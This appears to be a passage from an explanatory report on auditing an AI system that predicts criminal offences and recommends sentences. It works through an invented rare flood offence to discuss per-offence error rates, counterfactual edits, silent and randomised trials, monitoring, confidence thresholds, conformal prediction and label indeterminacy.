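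A system that finds every flood case can still raise false alarms. If it also gave the flood label to six cases of criminal damage, its precision for the flood offence would be 12 out of 18, or 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 87%. Recall and precision can also differ widely in real systems. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) tested a model on about 140,000 documents from US lawsuits. The model was right 77% of the time when it predicted a win for the plaintiff, but it identified only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs won.

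To check calibration, the auditors compare the system's stated confidence with these results. If its average confidence in the 18 flood labels was 70%, it looks well calibrated, but 45% or 85% would also have been within the interval. The same check is precise for theft, which has thousands of cases. Small samples also limit the check on recommended prison terms. If the differences between the recommended and actual terms have a standard deviation of ten months, the auditors can measure the average difference to within about half a month for criminal damage and about six months for the flood offence.

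The CAIL2018 network's high accuracy hid its failures on rare charges. Separate scores for each offence would have revealed them, but such scores cannot reveal a weakness that the training and test cases share, because cross-validation draws both from the same courts and years.

### Later years and other courts

Next, the auditors train the model on cases up to 2022 and test it on cases from 2023 to 2025. Recall for criminal damage falls from 94% to 88% on 420 later cases, a drop too large to be chance. For an offence with only 20 later cases, a drop from 94% to 85% would happen by chance about one time in nine, so the auditors can confirm a decline only for common offences or groups of rare ones.

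The auditors also leave out one court at a time, train the model on the others and test it on the court they left out. This test would have shown whether the Malaysian tool worked in Kuala Lumpur. But when they leave out the court on the river, the training data has no flood cases, so the model inevitably mislabels all 12 from that court. This result doesn't show how the full system would handle a flood case from another river.

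These tests cannot account for changes after 2025, such as an amendment to the statute. They still use facts that judges wrote after deciding the case.

### Changing the facts

The auditors can get more out of scarce cases by editing them. They first change details that should not matter, such as the defendant's name or the name of the court, and count how often the output changes. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of fairness in language models' sentencing, combines such counts into one measure:

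inconsistency = (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *p* is the share of documents in which changing one detail changes the prediction, and *w* gives more weight to details with more data. The study also checks whether there are more significant effects than chance would produce. Suppose the auditors test 30 irrelevant details at the 5% significance level and find that six affect the sentence. They would expect one or two by chance, and the probability of six or more is about 0.3%, so the system is almost certainly using information it should ignore.

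The auditors then change a fact that should matter, rewriting 200 criminal damage cases about walls and fences so that the defendant damaged a flood barrier. The system switches to the flood offence in 110 cases and keeps criminal damage in the other 90. Its recall on these cases is 55%, compared with 100% on the 12 real flood cases.

The auditors find the reason in the original judgments. The court on the river always wrote "river embankment", and the model had learned to rely on that phrase, so it treats damage to a steel floodgate as ordinary criminal damage. The 22% limit was correct only for new cases that resemble the 12 old ones, and none of the earlier steps could have shown that the system would fail so often on others.

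A lawyer has to read the edited cases, because an edit can leave details that no longer fit, such as a flood barrier that "kept the dogs in." The developer also must not train the system on the same kind of edits, or it may learn how the lawyers made them instead of the law, as the fine-tuned Chinese models seem to have done.

### Checking the program against a second one

A programmer who has not seen the system's code now writes the calculation again from the specification, and the auditors compare the two programs. The Dutch inspectors could run all 2.9 million possible inputs to OxRec, but a system that reads text has too many possible inputs to test them all. The auditors can still check everything outside the language model, including the table that links each offence to its legal minimum and maximum and the formula that produces the prison term.

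The auditors run both programs on all 20,000 past cases and on invented cases at every boundary, such as the exact age at which a different rule applies. A random sample of 1,000 past cases would have a 54% chance of containing no flood case, so it could miss an error in the flood offence's sentencing range. The auditors also check that the version installed in the courts gives the same results as the version they tested.

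Any mismatch means at least one program is wrong. If the error is in the specification itself, as it may have been for OxRec, both programs will reproduce it.

### Running the system unseen

So far the system has read only finished judgments. In an unseen trial, it stores a prediction for each new case as it arrives, and nobody looks at the prediction until the judge has ruled. The system has only the documents that exist before the ruling, so if its earlier scores depended on the wording of judgments, its accuracy will fall.

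Hospitals call this a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing a model on new patients in its intended setting without affecting their care. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can measure accuracy on incoming cases and reveal technical failures, but cannot directly show whether the tool saves time or changes decisions. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run these trials in very different ways and lack clear guidelines, so a court could not simply copy an established method from medicine.

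The courts in the example decide about 2,000 cases a year, so a six-month trial would cover about 1,000. There is a 55% chance that none of them would be a flood case. The trial would test the system's data connections and its handling of common offences well, but would provide almost no evidence about the rarest offences.

### Measuring the effect on judges

To find out whether the tool improves decisions, the courts have to show it to randomly chosen judges, or in randomly chosen cases, and compare the outcomes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran such a trial with a pretrial risk score. The score did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model made them less accurate.

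Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the usual design, randomising case by case, can misstate the effect of full use. In a Wisconsin trial, one judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who sees a score half the time may give it less weight than one who always sees it, because people like to treat their cases consistently. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less to a tool after many high-risk warnings or after noticing errors. If judges behave in these ways, the courts should also vary how often each judge sees the tool.

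Assigning whole judges to each group, instead of individual cases, makes the trial much larger because one judge's cases tend to resemble each other. Suppose prison terms have a standard deviation of ten months and the courts want the usual 80% chance of detecting a one-month change in the average. If they randomise case by case, they need about 1,570 cases in each group. If they randomise by judge, with 100 cases per judge and a correlation of 0.05 between cases from the same judge, they need about 9,300 per group, or more than nine years of cases in total.

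Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in *Man and Machine* (2026) that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Modest effects are hard to measure because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cases. A small country would probably have to run a trial of a predictor jointly with other countries.

### Monitoring after release

After judges start using the system, the auditors keep counting its errors under the offence in the final judgment. If they counted under the system's predicted offence, a flood case mislabelled as criminal damage would be missing from the flood count. There are about 140 criminal damage cases a year, so at an error rate of 6% the auditors expect eight or nine errors. If they investigate whenever there are 15 or more errors in a year, they will have a false alarm in about one year in 50. If the error rate doubles,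 they have about a 70% chance of noticing within a year.

By then the judges have seen the recommendations and may have been influenced by them. The courts can hide the recommendation in a random tenth of cases until the judge has decided, but that gives only 14 criminal damage cases a year that were decided independently, too few for a quick warning. The ten rarest offences have about 20 cases a year between them, so a lawyer can review every one.

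Medicine offers little guidance here either. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after release, found limited evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### Confidence thresholds

The audit has found offences for which the courts cannot rely on the system. The usual remedy is a confidence threshold, below which the system abstains. The threshold determines coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers.

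Saka shows how to choose the threshold from the costs. If the stated confidence is accurate, the expected cost of accepting an answer is the cost of an error times (1 − confidence). Accepting is worthwhile when this is no more than the cost of a human review:

confidence ≥ 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If a wrong sentence costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 95%.

The threshold misses errors that the system makes with high confidence. Suppose the system gave criminal damage a probability of at least 80% in 72 of the 90 edited flood cases it got wrong. An 80% threshold would stop only the other 18. The probability is high in the 72 cases because, without the phrase "river embankment", they resemble hundreds of criminal damage cases in the training data.

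Better measures of confidence help somewhat. In tests on human rights cases, Santosh and colleagues ran a model several times with random parts of the network switched off. The resulting probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ordinary softmax probability did, even for articles that accounted for less than 1% of violations. Penalising confident errors during training helped more with common articles than with rare ones, perhaps because there were too few rare cases for the penalty to work on.

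Separate thresholds for each outcome are another option, but they need enough cases of each. Saka set them for human rights cases, aiming to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, and repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the data. The error rate exceeded the limit in 1.5% of the splits for violations, the common outcome, and in 46% for cases without a violation, which make up about a tenth of the data.

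A second model can also act as a check. In the main test in *Commit or Abstain?*, nearly a third of the lists lacked the right holding, and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong one in 18.4% of the questions. Accepting its answer only when a much cheaper model agreed cut wrong picks to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. At these rates, the second model is worth using if a wrong citation is at least 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review. It doesn't help when both models make the same mistake, as with the Taiwanese inheritance question.

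### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible offences instead of one and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. For a guarantee of 95%, it works as follows:

1. Take a number *n* of past cases that the model has not trained on. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right offence.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and find the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. This score is the cutoff, *q*.
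3. For a new case, include every offence to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

The guarantee holds because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so its score is at or below *q* at least 95% of the time. This is true even for a poor model, which will produce larger prediction sets. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the coverage is an average over possible calibration sets (the *n* past cases), so coverage with any one set may be higher or lower.

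With 2,000 calibration cases, the cutoff is the 1,901st lowest score. If that score is 0.70, every offence with a probability of at least 30% enters the set. In the floodgate case, the model gives criminal damage 85% and the flood offence 12%, so the set contains only criminal damage. The guarantee still holds because flood cases are 0.06% of all cases, so the sets could leave out the flood offence every time and still include the correct offence in 95% of cases overall.

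This also happens with real data. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 50,000 photographs with a coverage target of 90%. The prediction sets included the right answer for 89.8% of all the photographs, but for only 50.8% of those showing water jugs.

The guarantee therefore has to hold for each offence, so each offence needs a cutoff computed from its own cases. With 12 flood cases and a target of 95%, the cutoff would be the 13th-lowest score (13 × 0.95 = 12.35, rounded up), but there are only 12 scores. The method then has to include the flood offence in every set, even in shoplifting cases. A cutoff needs at least 19 cases for 95% coverage and nine for 90%. At 90%, the 12 flood cases are enough, and the cutoff is their highest score. But there is still a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that the true coverage for flood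 cases is below 80%.

As a compromise, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) propose in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* to divide each probability by the class's base rate before applying a common cutoff. In the floodgate case, criminal damage gets 0.85/0.07, or about 12, and the flood offence gets 0.12/0.0006 = 200, so the flood offence now enters the set first. The guarantee still covers only the average over all cases. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) goes further and guarantees the average coverage across classes, weighting each class equally. Even then, the flood offence could still have zero coverage, because 92.3% coverage on the other 39 offences is enough to bring the average to 90%.

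All these methods assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The 12 embankment cases would produce a cutoff that suits embankments, and the correct outcome for the floodgate case could still fall outside its prediction set. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, address part of this problem with a variant for cases where a model is confidently wrong. It generally improved coverage for individual classes, but they tested it on images.

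Conformal prediction still has few legal applications. Kuchibhotla and Berk tested it on data from a probation and parole department in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021), and found that its estimates of uncertainty could differ dramatically from those in the usual error tables. In Saka's 2026 tests, overall coverage reached its target at every level.

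### Withholding the number

The simplest form of abstention is to give no result below a minimum number of cases. The US Sentencing Commission runs an online platform for federal judges called JSIN, which shows how courts sentenced similar offenders over the past five fiscal years. Offenders count as similar if they share the same main sentencing guideline, offence level and criminal history category. According to the Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* page, JSIN gives no figures if fewer than three matching offenders received a prison sentence, because the numbers would be too small for meaningful analysis.

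Three cases is a low minimum. If the sentences have a standard deviation of ten months, an average of three has a margin of error of about 25 months either way. But JSIN counts only close matches, so it would often show nothing for an offence with 12 cases spread over several offence levels, and a judge who gets no figure knows that there were too few matching cases. JSIN does not predict anything, but its users can still misread an average, depending on which cases it includes. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, objected in 2021 that the averages covered only prison sentences, which made typical sentences look longer than they were. JSIN now has an optional filter that adds the other sentences.

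Requiring at least 59 cases per offence would remove ten offences from the invented system. The courts could try to validate the system on those offences with test cases written by experts. Bringing all ten up to 59 would take 390 new cases, or 1,170 hours of work if one lawyer needs two hours to write each case and another needs an hour to check it. Experts can include the floodgates and pumping stations that past records lack, but they will also leave out facts that nobody thought of. Written cases are not a random sample of future ones, so 59 correct answers would not prove an error rate below 5% in court.

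The other option is to give no output for the ten offences. This requires the system to identify a flood case correctly, because if it classifies the case as criminal damage, it will recommend a sentence as usual. The courts can solve this by taking the offence from the prosecutor's charge instead of the model's prediction and switching the system off for any charge on the list. When the prosecutor has also overlooked the flood offence, it can help to add a fixed note to every criminal damage recommendation, mentioning the flood offence and stating that the system cannot assess it.

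### Cost, burden and the doubtful standard

Courts with small budgets may find the full audit too expensive, but some steps cost much less than others. Counting cases, scoring each offence and checking the program use data that the courts already have. In the invented example, these steps and the edited cases revealed the worst faults. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends making the best use of existing data and silent trials before turning to randomised trials, which are expensive. A court that cannot afford the cheaper steps has little basis for trusting the tool.

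Judges have little extra work before release, because they don't see the predictor's recommendations during the trial run. Afterwards they would have to note why they departed from a recommendation. If they departed in two-thirds of cases, the rate in Sabah and Sarawak, and each note took five minutes, 2,000 cases a year would require about 110 hours of work across all the judges. When the predictor abstains, judges have no extra work, because they have to decide the sentence anyway.

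A harder objection is that every score so far treats the court's decision as the right answer. Researchers call this label indeterminacy, the subject of *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025). *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) modelled individual judges' decisions in criminal cases. The most important factors were the defendant's age and an immigration hold for one judge, and the defendant's sex and age for another. A system that predicts the second judge's decisions perfectly may be copying a bias.

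The objection affects rare offences most. If one of the 12 flood judgments was wrong and the system agreed with it, the system made one error in 12, and its highest plausible error rate rises from 22% to 34%. Twelve judgments are few enough for a panel of three judges to review them all. Pathologists, who often disagree about diagnoses, also test AI against the consensus of several experts.

There may be no single right prison term for a case, but the panel can still provide a benchmark. The auditors could give three judges the same 50 files and measure how far their sentences differ. If the judges typically differ by four months and the system is off by four months, its errors are no larger than the judges' ordinary disagreement. The benchmark is useful only if the files include some from each of the rare offences, because judges may disagree more about offences they seldom see.
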